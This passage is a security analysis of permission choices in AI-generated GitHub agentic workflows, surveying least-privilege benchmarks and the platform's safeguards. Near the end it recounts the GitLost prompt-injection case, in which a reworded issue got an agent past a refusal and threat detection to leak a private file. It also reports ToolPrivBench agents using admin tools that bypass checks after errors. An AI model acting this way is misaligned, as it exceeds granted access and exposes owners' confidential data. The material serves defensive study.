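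Half of the score is for tool use. This part counts the calls that match the log in order, with the right tool and arguments, and divides by the number of calls in the log or in the run, whichever is larger. If the log has three calls and the workflow makes the same three plus two unnecessary ones, its tool-use score is 3/5. The other half of the score is a language model's grade for the final answer.

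Hao and colleagues tested FlowScout on requests about finance, sports, travel and weather. The main comparison was ReAct, the ordinary kind of agent that decides each step as it goes:

| | ReAct | FlowScout | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use score | 0.39 | 0.75 | 92.69% |
| Answer score | 0.63 | 0.74 | 17.66% |

Tool use improved much more than the answers did. The search was still essential. On finance requests, it raised the answer score from 0.21 for the first workflow to 0.73. That search took over 15 hours, and across all four domains the finished workflows took about twice as long per request as ReAct. The models that wrote and ran the workflows, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were older ones, but the finance workflow kept about 98% of its answer score when Hao and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-32B instead.

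The method suits a team that wants to automate something it already does. A project with years of hand-labeled issues has good reference answers for triage, though probably no log of tool calls. A new kind of report would have no past examples, so FlowScout would have nothing to search with.

### Adding control words to a plan

In *RunAgent*, Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) keep plans in ordinary language, as GitHub does, but add a few reserved words. `IF` makes a step conditional, `GOTO` jumps to another step, and `FORALL` repeats a step for every item in a list. They added `FORALL` because they found that models told to do something for every item often do it for only some. This mistake would be easy to miss in a workflow meant to check every open issue.

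Before running a plan, RunAgent works out a list of conditions that a correct solution must meet. It then carries out one step at a time, checks the output against the relevant conditions and retries if the output violates any. On 1,000 calendar-scheduling problems, all using GPT-4o, the results were:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o following a written plan | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o without a plan | 58.3% |
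| RunAgent without condition checks | 75.4% |
| RunAgent | 81.1% |

The written plan made GPT-4o perform worse. Srivastava and colleagues think the model processes a plan as a whole and doesn't reliably follow it step by step. On trip planning, however, the plan raised GPT-4o's score from 3.07% to 6.69%. RunAgent reached only 14.73% on those problems, while PlanGEN, an earlier planning system that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 41.63%. GPT-4o was already much weaker than Gemini at trip planning, and better control of the steps didn't make up for that.

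RunAgent also has a fallback that would be risky in an unattended workflow. If a step keeps failing its checks, a model answers directly and the run continues without further checks on that step. The run still finishes, so the failure is only visible to someone who reads the log. An unattended triage workflow would do better to stop and report the problem.

### Running correctly and doing what somebody meant

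Benchmarks have come closer to measuring what users care about. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao et al., 2025) scored workflows by how well their steps and connections matched a reference. This method penalizes good workflows with unusual designs, and a high score doesn't show that a workflow will run. Zhong and colleagues improved on it by running the workflows and judging the output.

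Even so, a benchmark counts an output as correct when it satisfies an instruction that somebody carefully made unambiguous. ARTIC measures correctness against an existing procedure, and FlowScout measures it against a set of past answers. The triage request from the previous section comes with none of these. An agent could write a workflow that runs every time and assigns each issue to the person listed in CODEOWNERS, when the maintainer wanted issues to go to whoever was on duty that week. The workflow would pass every automatic check, but the maintainer could catch the mistake by trying it on a few old issues before turning it on. This takes a few minutes and is probably the best test available when there is no written procedure.

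Neither a trial like this nor Chat2Workflow's two measures will detect excess permissions. The pass checks require certain nodes but allow extra ones, so a workflow with an unneeded node for sending requests to outside websites can pass if the model declares that node. The workflow also resolves the test case if its output is right. FlowScout's tool-use score penalizes unnecessary calls, but each tool-calling node selects from all the available tools at run time. In the finance tests, there were 341 available tools, however few the workflow used.

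No authoring benchmark appears to score excess permissions. The nearest is AuthBench, in which models generate a least-privilege permission set, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). *CreepScope* (2026) defines excess as the permissions an agent can reach minus those it needs, but applies this to running agents rather than newly written workflows. An authoring benchmark would also need to accept more than one right answer. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had several minimal permission sets, each allowing different operations.

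## How permissions are chosen

A generated workflow gets its access from three places. The authoring agent starts from defaults in its instructions, which the product's vendor wrote. It then infers from the description what access the task needs. The workflow may also act through an account or token that somebody connected earlier, with whatever access that account already has. In the triage workflow, the full command shell is a default, and read access to issues follows from the task. If the workflow used a maintainer's stored token, it would also have the maintainer's access.

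Unlike a poorly inferred permission, which affects only one workflow, a poor default affects every workflow written under it. Permissions that come from a connected account are the hardest to check, because the workflow file may not show what the account can do.

### GitHub's defaults

In the March 2026 instructions, GitHub tells the authoring agent to start from `permissions: read-all` and add write permissions only if absolutely necessary. GitHub's own triage sample doesn't follow these instructions. GitHub gives no reason for starting so broadly, but it is probably that reading changes nothing in the repository, while a missing read permission can spoil a run when nobody is there to fix it. A triage workflow and a security audit would contain the same line, so a reviewer can no longer learn anything about the task from the permission list. In its permissions reference, GitHub recommends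 `read-all` more narrowly, for workflows that inspect things.

Read access can also expose confidential information. The triage workflow reads text from strangers and posts comments, which anyone can see in a public repository. If a stranger's issue tricks the running agent into quoting something confidential, the read permissions determine what it can quote.

The `default` toolset probably makes workflows more reliable, because the authoring agent doesn't have to predict exactly which operations the running agent will try. It also includes operations that triage never needs, although the token still limits which of them work. For example, a tool for reading pull requests should fail if the permission list covers only contents and issues. `read-all` largely removes that limit for reading. The newer `gh-proxy` mode doesn't use MCP toolsets, so most of the limits presumably have to come from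 the permission list.

The shell accepts every command by default because GitHub relies on the sandbox to contain the effects. Under the March instructions, this default applies when the sandbox is active, meaning the author has configured it or restricted the network. An open shell prevents failures such as the agent choosing `awk` when the author allowed only `grep`. But a shell can also do the work of many other tools, including ones the author deliberately left out, so the list of tools becomes a poor guide to what the agent can do.

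For public triage, GitHub recommends `roles: read` so that issues from outsiders start a run. This also lets anyone with a GitHub account use up some of the model budget and supply the text that the agent reads. A maintainer could instead start each run after glancing at the issue, but that would give up much of the automation. Triage needs this default more than the other three.

GitHub's defaults depend on its other safeguards. Broad read access is easier to justify if every write goes through a safe output, as is an open shell if it runs inside a sandbox. If one of those safeguards fails, the permission list has to limit the damage, but `read-all` makes that list broad.

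GitHub Agentic Workflows is read-only by default, which is still better than the defaults of many conventional workflows. A conventional workflow with no permission list gets the repository's default permissions, which can include write access to most resources (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, *Granite*, 2026).

### Access that comes with an account

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope. The assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on any repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools in that repository.

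In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve another repository. People who don't want to create a new token for each task have a reason to use one with broad permissions.

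An authoring agent that builds with connected accounts, as in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, chooses which account to use but not what the account can do. The most serious problem with this is that an automation's access can depend on the seniority of the person who requested it. GitLab avoids this by using dedicated service accounts.

Security researchers call the underlying risk the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have. For example, a stranger who files an issue can't read a company's private repositories, but an agent that triages the issue with a maintainer's token can. Because the token is valid, the service has no reason to reject the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should check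 each action against what the person behind it delegated, not just whether the agent holds a credential.

GitHub's built-in token avoids much of this, since it covers one repository and expires after the job. But one permission, `id-token: write`, can still lead to access elsewhere. According to GitHub, it allows no changes to the repository but lets the workflow request a short-lived token for signing in to a cloud provider such as AWS. The provider's settings determine what the workflow can do there, so a reviewer who reads only the workflow file can see that it may sign in to AWS, but not whether it can delete a database. The compiler prints a reminder to check the provider's trust policies, but this doesn't count as a warning, so it won't stop a build that treats warnings as errors.

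### Counting excess and shortfall

Let G be the set of permissions a workflow has and N the set its task needs. The excess is G − N, the permissions it has but doesn't need. The shortfall is N − G, the permissions it needs but doesn't have. Under least privilege, both are empty.

For the triage workflow, N contains `contents: read` to look up owners in CODEOWNERS and `issues: read` to read the new issue and search for duplicates. N excludes the permission for billing model calls and the permissions for writes, which a separate job performs.

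The size of G under `read-all` depends on which list one uses. GitHub's permissions reference lists 11 key read permissions. Moazen and colleagues list 16 permissions for the built-in token, 15 of which allow read access.

| Permission list | Size of G | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contents: read` and `issues: read` | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `read-all`, counting GitHub's key permissions | 11 | 9 | 0 |
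| `read-all`, counting all 15 | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| `none` | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Some permissions are riskier than others, which the count doesn't reflect. Moazen and colleagues rate 11 of the 13 excess permissions as low risk in public repositories, since most of what they reveal is public anyway. They rate the other two, `security-events` and `vulnerability-alerts`, as medium risk. A triage comment that revealed an unpatched vulnerability could do real harm, so those two matter more than the rest combined. The risks would be higher in a private repository.

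The same calculation works for writes. Without its `safe-outputs` block, a triage workflow could only create an issue, so it would have an excess of one and a shortfall of three.

N also depends on how the agent interprets the request. If the repository has no CODEOWNERS file and the agent looks at who fixed similar issues, it probably needs `pull-requests: read`, and the list with two permissions has a shortfall of one. If the agent has to look up who belongs to a team in the organization, it needs `members`, a permission that GitHub reserves for GitHub Apps. The built-in token can't supply it, so even `read-all`, with an excess of 13, has a shortfall of one.

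### Choosing a broad tool when a narrow one would do

The most detailed evidence on how models handle excess access concerns agents that are already running. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a powerful tool would be reasonable if the lower-privilege tools couldn't do the job.

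The agent has five turns. The first call to a lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but retrying it works. The higher-privilege tools work the first time. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%, and newer models may do even better.

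In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent tries the normal enrollment tool, which is briefly unavailable. It then uses an administrator's tool that bypasses the usual checks. The student ends up in the right course, and the agent reports success.

The better models mostly turned to higher-privilege tools after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but used one in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The benchmark makes this pattern more likely, since every lower-privilege tool fails at first and no higher-privilege tool ever does. Real services don't fail in such a regular pattern, so the rates don't measure how often agents misuse their access in ordinary tasks. But services do go down briefly, and a workflow that runs every day will eventually meet such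 errors. The agent might then use an excess permission that had gone unused for months.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. One of them, general safety training, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it hardly helped. Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since a request like enrolling a student doesn't sound harmful.

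Prompt instructions did better when they told the agent to prefer tools with minimal privileges, avoid elevated ones unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. They reduced the over-privilege rate, but the effect weakened once tools started to fail, when the instructions matter most.

Training for the specific behavior worked best. The models learned first from worked examples and then from rewards. A model scored 1 for finishing with only lower-privilege tools, 0.3 for using a higher-privilege tool after trying all the lower-privilege ones, and −1 for using one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. Errors in training and in the test followed the same pattern, a failure and then a success, so the models may have partly just learned to try again.

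None of this directly measures how an authoring agent writes a permission list, but one that repairs a failed workflow is in a similar position. If it mistakes a temporary error for missing access, it may add a permission that the workflow then keeps.

### Predicting permissions from the task

An authoring agent has to predict which permissions a workflow will need before it has run. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarizes the AuthBench benchmark finding that frontier models can withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't need.

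If the agent knew every operation in advance, the rest would be a calculation. Let C be the operations and give each permission p a weight w(p), which is higher for riskier permissions. The smallest sufficient set S is the one that minimizes

`Σ w(p), for p in S`

while allowing every operation in C. For triage, `issues: read` covers reading and searching issues, and `contents: read` covers CODEOWNERS. With every weight set to 1, the pair costs 2 and `read-all` costs 15. There can be a tie, and then somebody has to decide which set they prefer.

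This kind of calculation suits a program outside the model, which can apply the result regardless of how the model behaves. Yang and colleagues classify MiniScope, a least-privilege framework for authorizing agents' tool calls, as research on such outside controls. These controls still require knowing C. If the authoring agent leaves an operation off the list, the calculation will produce a minimal set of permissions for the wrong workflow.

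*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tests how well a model can predict permissions directly from the text of a task, without using a list of operations. The study uses 600 requests from six departments of an invented company, each labeled with the minimum permissions it needs from a set of 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only six examples, and a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

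| Method | Tasks with an excess | Tasks with a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Claude Haiku granted more permissions, so fewer tasks lacked one they needed. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate because an attacker can't use a missing permission. That choice is defensible for an unattended workflow, as long as somebody notices the failed runs.

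The main result compares permissions chosen by task with permissions chosen by department. Each of the 15 permissions counts for 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to what their department may use removed 27.9% of those points on average, leaving about 22 per task. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving fewer than five points, of which only about half a point was excess.

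The 84.4% includes credit for removing permissions that the task needed, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and at least 90% of granted permissions, averaged across the 15 types, had to be needed. No setting of either model met both conditions.

Noyan also tested fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests in the same task. The rules had no effect when the model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. With the model switched off, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of three departments' access, but also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the pair. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules while the agent runs, so that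 they block a task only when it tries to use both permissions.

All 600 requests were legitimate, and an attacker who can alter a task's text can also influence the prediction. Generated workflows are somewhat less exposed to this, because the description usually comes from a member of the team. But one description has to cover every future run, while Noyan's system makes a new prediction for each task.

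### Training an agent to use less

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but an agent can also learn to use less than it has. Tu and Tu tested this in August 2026 with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that worked in a command shell and with MCP tools. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: writing, executing code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and making lasting changes. For a whole run, they take the highest score of each kind and subtract what the task required:

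`excess = max(used − required, 0)`

This is the same subtraction as G − N, but it measures the access an agent used or tried to use, not the access it had. An agent with `read-all` that reads only issues would have no excess by this measure.

The reward during training favors finishing the task with adequate evidence and penalizes excess authority, forbidden reads and blocked actions. After 1,500 training tasks, Tu and Tu tested the model on 500 others, with several attempts at each:

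| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished without excess authority | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |

Most of the 34-percentage-point gain in the first row comes from the model getting better at the tasks. Safe successes rose by 988, while attempts with excess authority fell by only 109. The tasks also came from the same synthetic environment as the training, and Tu and Tu chose the best of three training runs. In a smaller test, the other two runs reached about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the chosen run.

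The training didn't transfer to ToolPrivBench on its own, where the over-privilege rate was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. When Tu and Tu added instructions about privileges, the rate fell to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the original. They then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modeled on ToolPrivBench, and its rate fell to 38.1% without the instructions and 26.7% with them.

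Training and instructions therefore seem to work better together than separately. But even in the best result, the model still used unnecessary privileges in about a quarter of the scenarios, and Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission gates and sandboxes. A team that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so most people who write workflows can change only the permission list and the prompt.

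### Elastic least privilege

A fixed permission list has to cover the most demanding moment of a run, even if that lasts only a few minutes. Parkinson and colleagues propose letting access grow and shrink during the run. An agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily get more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each addition expires and draws on a budget that refills over time. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, is shown how much of the budget an addition would use before it decides. It is also shown how much the agent's unused access is using, and can give that access back.

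The price per minute is

`s · Σ (h · w)`

where the sum covers everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, which in their example is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. With one of the three, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price. It also remembers what the agent has already read, so returning access to private data doesn't make it safe to publish afterwards.

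In one example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent reads the code for 14 minutes, borrows write access once it knows what to change, and returns it six minutes later, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for the full 20 minutes would have used 240.

The forbidden combination is a stronger reason not to give the triage workflow `read-all` than the 13 excess permissions are. The workflow already has two of the three elements, because it reads untrusted text and posts comments. `read-all` would add the third by giving it access to vulnerability alerts.

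The proposal is untested. The example comes from a short simulation whose numbers Parkinson and colleagues picked to illustrate the idea, and they say that nobody knows whether planners would respond to the prices. Prompt instructions had a limited effect on ToolPrivBench, which is a reason to doubt that they would, although a budget that runs out is harder to ignore than advice. Unattended workflows also pose a practical problem, because an agent that needs more than its budget allows asks its owner, who may be asleep. In the simulation, such requests expire after 30 minutes.

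### What a short description leaves out

A short description can be enough to choose permissions when the task is narrow and the platform has a permission that fits it, as is probably true of labeling new issues by type. The full triage request is harder because the permissions depend on how the agent finds "the right team members". Tu and Tu describe another benchmark, FORTIS, in which ten frontier models had to choose the least powerful skill sufficient for a task. They chose overly powerful skills more often when the request was incomplete or emphasized convenience. Requests to an authoring agent are often like that, since people use these agents for convenience.

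*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) studies a related problem in agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. In one example, a skill analyzes a repository, collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is part of the task if the user asked for it to be synchronized, but excessive if the user asked for a local summary. A list of safe and unsafe actions therefore can't determine whether an action like this is excessive without the user's request.

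Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorize it or if the task still succeeds without it. To check the second condition, SkillScope removes the action and runs the task again. It found at least one over-privileged action in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, just under 10%. When Wu and colleagues restricted those actions to requests that call for them, the number that occurred in their tests fell by 88.56%, and every legitimate task tested still succeeded. An author could test a generated workflow in a similar way, by removing one permission at a time and running the workflow on a few old issues. This would take a little longer than an ordinary trial, but it would reveal unneeded permissions, which an ordinary trial can't do.

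Trials will miss needs that arise only rarely. For example, perhaps one issue in a hundred refers to a discussion that the agent has to read to understand the report. Granting `discussions: read` gives the workflow a permission it doesn't need in the other 99 runs, but without it the agent handles that one issue badly. Neither choice gives every run exactly the permissions it needs, and the authoring agent can't tell from the description how often the need will arise. Granting a harmless read permission seems fine, but for access to secrets or production systems, it would be better to let the rare run fail and have a person deal with it.

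Even a correct prediction can grant too much access if the available permissions are too coarse. The triage workflow needs one file, CODEOWNERS, but `contents: read` lets it read all the code. Noyan found the same problem with `database_read`, which doesn't distinguish between harmless and sensitive data. This permission accounted for 34% of the remaining risk from excess grants, and a better model wouldn't have fixed the problem.

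Permissions in GitHub Actions are also coarse because they apply to a whole job, not to its individual steps. Moazen and colleagues describe a job with three steps that checks the formatting of documents in a pull request. One step downloads the code, another lists the files that changed, and the last posts comments. Only the last needs write access to pull requests, but all three have it. The step that lists changed files uses tj-actions/changed-files, a third-party component that an attacker compromised in March 2025. The attack exposed credentials in workflow logs and affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. With write access to pull requests, a compromised component could also approve malicious changes.

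The permissions a step needs can depend on what triggers the job. For example, one component needs read access to pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but needs no permissions when a code push starts it.

Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from popular repositories and found that 46.3% of the jobs were over-privileged. They count a job as over-privileged if any step has a permission that only another step needs. Even a job with the shortest possible permission list counts if its steps have different needs, so the figure is a poor measure of how carefully people chose permissions. Among jobs with several steps whose needs were known, 97% were over-privileged.

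The Granite system gives each step in a job a substitute token and keeps the real one in a separate program. That program checks every request to GitHub against the step's permissions and forwards only those the permissions allow. In tests on over-privileged jobs, Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and slowed steps by 7.9% on average. To use Granite, an organization must run jobs on its own machines. Of 48 real jobs, 39 worked both with and without Granite, eight failed either way, and Granite blocked one, as intended.

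GitHub Agentic Workflows already runs the agent separately from the job that performs its writes, which removes the most dangerous kind of permission sharing. Granite would help less with the sharing that remains, because the agent's whole run probably counts as a single step. The same policy would cover reading CODEOWNERS, searching for duplicates and following a stranger's hidden instruction. To narrow the agent's permissions further, an author could have a separate job fetch CODEOWNERS and pass only that file to the agent, which would then not need `contents: read`. An authoring agent could easily write that extra job, but nothing in the triage request would prompt it to.

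## What limits a workflow whatever its author chose

If the triage workflow has `read-all` and nobody opens the file before it starts running, several protections still limit what the agent can do in the repository. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, GitHub designed them on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. Some are part of the platform, but others are settings in the same file as the permission list, so an authoring agent that chooses permissions carelessly could also set these carelessly.

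A single write is subject to nearly all of these limits. For example, the running agent in the triage workflow might find an issue unclear and try to post a comment asking for more details.

### What the compiler rejects

The first limits apply before the workflow runs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler checks that the frontmatter uses valid fields and values. It also accepts only approved expressions (placeholders that GitHub Actions fills in during a run), none of which may contain a secret. Where a workflow uses a third-party component, the compiler replaces the version label with a hash that identifies the exact code. The workflow then keeps running that code even if an attacker later takes over the component and puts new code under the old label. A hash fixed before March 2025 would have protected a workflow from the compromised version of tj-actions/changed-files.

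Strict mode also rejects write permissions, outdated fields and wildcard domains (entries that cover every address under a name), and it requires explicit network settings. If the authoring agent added `issues: write` to let the triage agent post comments directly, the workflow wouldn't compile, and the authoring agent would have to declare a safe output instead. An author can avoid this restriction by turning strict mode off.

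None of the four checks limits read access, so the compiler accepts `read-all` without a warning. It compares the settings with fixed rules and doesn't consider the task, so it won't flag a triage workflow's access to security alerts, which triage doesn't need. Three outside scanners can look for other problems, such as ways for a workflow to gain higher privileges, but in GitHub's example the author has to request them when compiling.

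The compiler also protects only the workflows it compiles. GitHub Actions will run a conventional workflow file that someone pushes to the repository. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens to add a small workflow to repositories belonging to more than 850 accounts. The workflow printed the repository's secrets in its log. A coding agent with push access could also add a conventional workflow, for ordinary reasons, and that workflow would run without most of the protections described here.

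### Who starts a run and whose text the agent reads

When somebody opens an issue, a first job checks whether their role allows them to start the workflow. Setting `roles: read` loosens this check for public triage.

The check applies to the person who triggered the workflow, who may not have written the text the agent reads. For example, some workflows start when somebody assigns an issue. If a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check, and the agent then reads what the stranger wrote.

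A second job cleans up the text. It disables mentions of other users so that nobody gets an unwanted notification. It also turns HTML tags into harmless text, replaces links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)" and cuts off text beyond half a megabyte. This blocks several technical tricks, but the job has to leave ordinary English alone because the agent needs to read the bug report. Even an instruction in an HTML comment, which a person reading the page wouldn't see, loses only its angle brackets and still reaches the agent.

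Integrity filtering, which hides content below a chosen level of trust, deals with strangers' instructions more directly. In public repositories, GitHub automatically sets the level to `approved`, which leaves only content from owners, members and collaborators. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, content from first-time users with no history falls under the lowest ordinary level, `none`, so to read it, a public triage workflow has to turn this protection almost completely off. The filter works on tool call results, so it may miss text the workflow has already copied into the prompt.

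Integrity filtering addresses whether the agent should trust a text, not whether the public may read it. Everything in a private repository counts as `approved`, so the filter wouldn't keep a private file out of a public comment. The `repos` field can help by limiting the agent to named repositories, but somebody has to set it.

### Inside the sandbox

The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions, inside a container, an isolated environment on the machine. Other containers hold the credentials. A proxy has the key for the model, and the MCP gateway, which starts the MCP servers, has their tokens. If a stranger wrote an issue instructing the triage agent to print every credential it could find, the agent should find none.

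The agent and any other program in its container can still send requests to the model through the proxy. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to tell the agent's requests from those of other programs. A malicious program could therefore run up a bill for model calls without seeing the key.

The isolation is also incomplete, because coding agents need compilers and other programs from the machine. GitHub makes the machine's files visible to the agent, mostly as read-only, and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and utility. The agent could still read a secret in a folder that GitHub hadn't covered.

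A firewall limits which websites the agent can reach, which prevents a misled agent from sending the repository's code to an attacker's server. The author can loosen this limit by adding domains singly or in bundles such as `python`, which covers the sites that Python programs download packages from. GitHub uses the same list to decide which links to keep when it cleans up text, so adding a domain for package downloads also allows links to that domain.

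The firewall doesn't help when information leaves through GitHub itself. The attackers Help Net Security describes collected stolen secrets through GitHub's own interface, so security teams had no suspicious domain to block. A public comment can leak information in much the same way.

All of these protections rely on the virtual machine that runs the workflow. GitHub usually supplies it, but if the description includes "have it run on our self-hosted runners", the workflow runs on the organization's own machine, and the organization becomes responsible for isolating it. That request can matter more to security than the whole permission list. One version of the attack that Help Net Security describes searches self-hosted runners for tokens and keys.

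### From a requested comment to a posted one

When the triage agent calls `add-comment`, nothing appears on GitHub yet. The safe outputs server only saves the request in a file.

After the agent finishes, a redaction step searches the saved files for the workflow's secrets and masks all but the first three characters of each. This step runs even if an earlier one failed, but it recognizes only exact copies of the secrets. GitHub's masking of ordinary logs has the same limitation, and the attackers in Help Net Security's report got past that masking by converting each secret to a different text encoding. An author can add more patterns to mask, but it is hard to anticipate every encoding.

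A separate threat detection job then runs, in which another agent looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this agent receives the workflow's prompt, the requested writes and any proposed code. GitHub blocks all of the run's safe outputs if the agent finds a threat or if the check itself breaks down, so a network error during the check could stop the workflow from replying to a bug report.

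Threat detection has some blind spots:

- By default it uses the same AI engine as the workflow, so wording that misleads one agent may well mislead the other.
- It examines saved files and not the live repository, so it may have no way to tell whether a quoted paragraph came from a public file or a private one.
- The secrets it looks for are mainly credentials, such as passwords and API keys. A page from a confidential product plan doesn't look like either.

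Authors can add their own instructions and scanners, which would cover some of these gaps. They can also remove the AI analysis or set `threat-detection: false` to skip the whole check. GitHub suggests temporarily disabling the AI check as a troubleshooting step when it always fails. That is a sensible test, but an agent repairing a workflow might forget to turn the check back on, and the comments would look the same as before.

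If the check finds nothing, ordinary code compares the request with the safe outputs the author declared. It allows only the permitted kinds and numbers of writes and removes unwanted content such as disallowed links. A job with `issues: write` then posts the comment. This permission would also let the job close issues, but the agent never has it and has stopped running by then.

For triage, this usefully limits the damage. Whatever a stranger's issue leads the agent to attempt, a single run can post at most one comment, make five calls to add labels and assign one person. It can't delete code or close an issue. But somebody who files 50 issues could get 50 bad comments. The author can also raise the limits or declare more kinds of writes. InfoQ pointed out that direct write permissions and custom jobs bypass this route altogether.

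The limits count writes, but a single comment is enough to publish a confidential file.

### Fixed limits and configured limits

Only a few of these protections hold whatever the workflow file contains. On GitHub's own machines, the author can't weaken the virtual machine's isolation. The built-in token covers one repository, no matter how many permissions the workflow lists. Redaction always runs, and safe outputs take effect only after the agent has finished.

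Strict mode, the allowed domains, the trust level, threat detection and the permitted writes all depend on the configuration. The defaults are mostly cautious, so a workflow has a good deal of protection if the authoring agent leaves them alone. The risk is greater when the agent changes a setting to make the workflow run, or because the task seems to require it, as public triage seems to require a different trust level.

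GitHub acknowledges this in its security documentation, which attributes configuration-level failures partly to "misconfigurations, overly permissive specifications" and warns that dividing a run into stages doesn't protect against wrongly assigned permissions. The warning was in the documentation by May 2026, and less than two months later a security company demonstrated the problem in practice.

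### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a way to make an agentic workflow publish the contents of a private repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested. When somebody assigned an issue, the workflow read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

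The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a routine request from a colleague but also asked for a file from a private repository. The agent fetched the file and included it in its public reply. The repositories were Noma's own, and the file was a nearly empty README (a project's introductory page). A real attacker could have asked for anything the agent's token could read.

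mcp.directory's *GitLost* quotes the settings from the researchers' public repository. They allowed the workflow to read contents, issues and pull requests and to add a comment, nearly the same permissions as in the triage illustration. Access to the private repository came from a separate token with broader access, which does not appear in the quoted settings. Even a careful reviewer of that file would have had little reason to object.

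Most of the protections either allowed what happened or had no bearing on it:

| Protection | Effect in Noma's test |
|---|---|
| Ban on write permissions | None, because the workflow only had read permissions |
| Role check | None, because the researchers assigned the issue themselves |
| Network allowlist | None, because the file left through a comment on GitHub |
| Limit on comments | None, because the attack needed only one |
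| Secret redaction | None, because the README contained no credentials |
| Threat detection | Did not block the comment |
| Token limited to one repository | Not in use, but would have prevented the leak |

It isn't clear how integrity filtering would have treated the same issue if a real stranger had filed it. The default level for public repositories might have hidden the text, unless the workflow had already copied it into the prompt. But a workflow meant to answer the public would probably use a lower level.

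Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request at first but complied after a small change in wording made it seem like part of an existing task. The article calls the product Copilot, although the workflow file names Claude. mcp.directory instead describes the change in wording as a way past the threat detection job. The initial refusal seems more likely to have come from the running agent than from that later check, but the comment got past both.

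### Design flaw or misconfiguration

Noma considers GitLost a design problem. In *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, describes a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. The agent could read private repositories while taking in text from a public one, and it could publish the result in a comment. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid this combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out under any circumstances.

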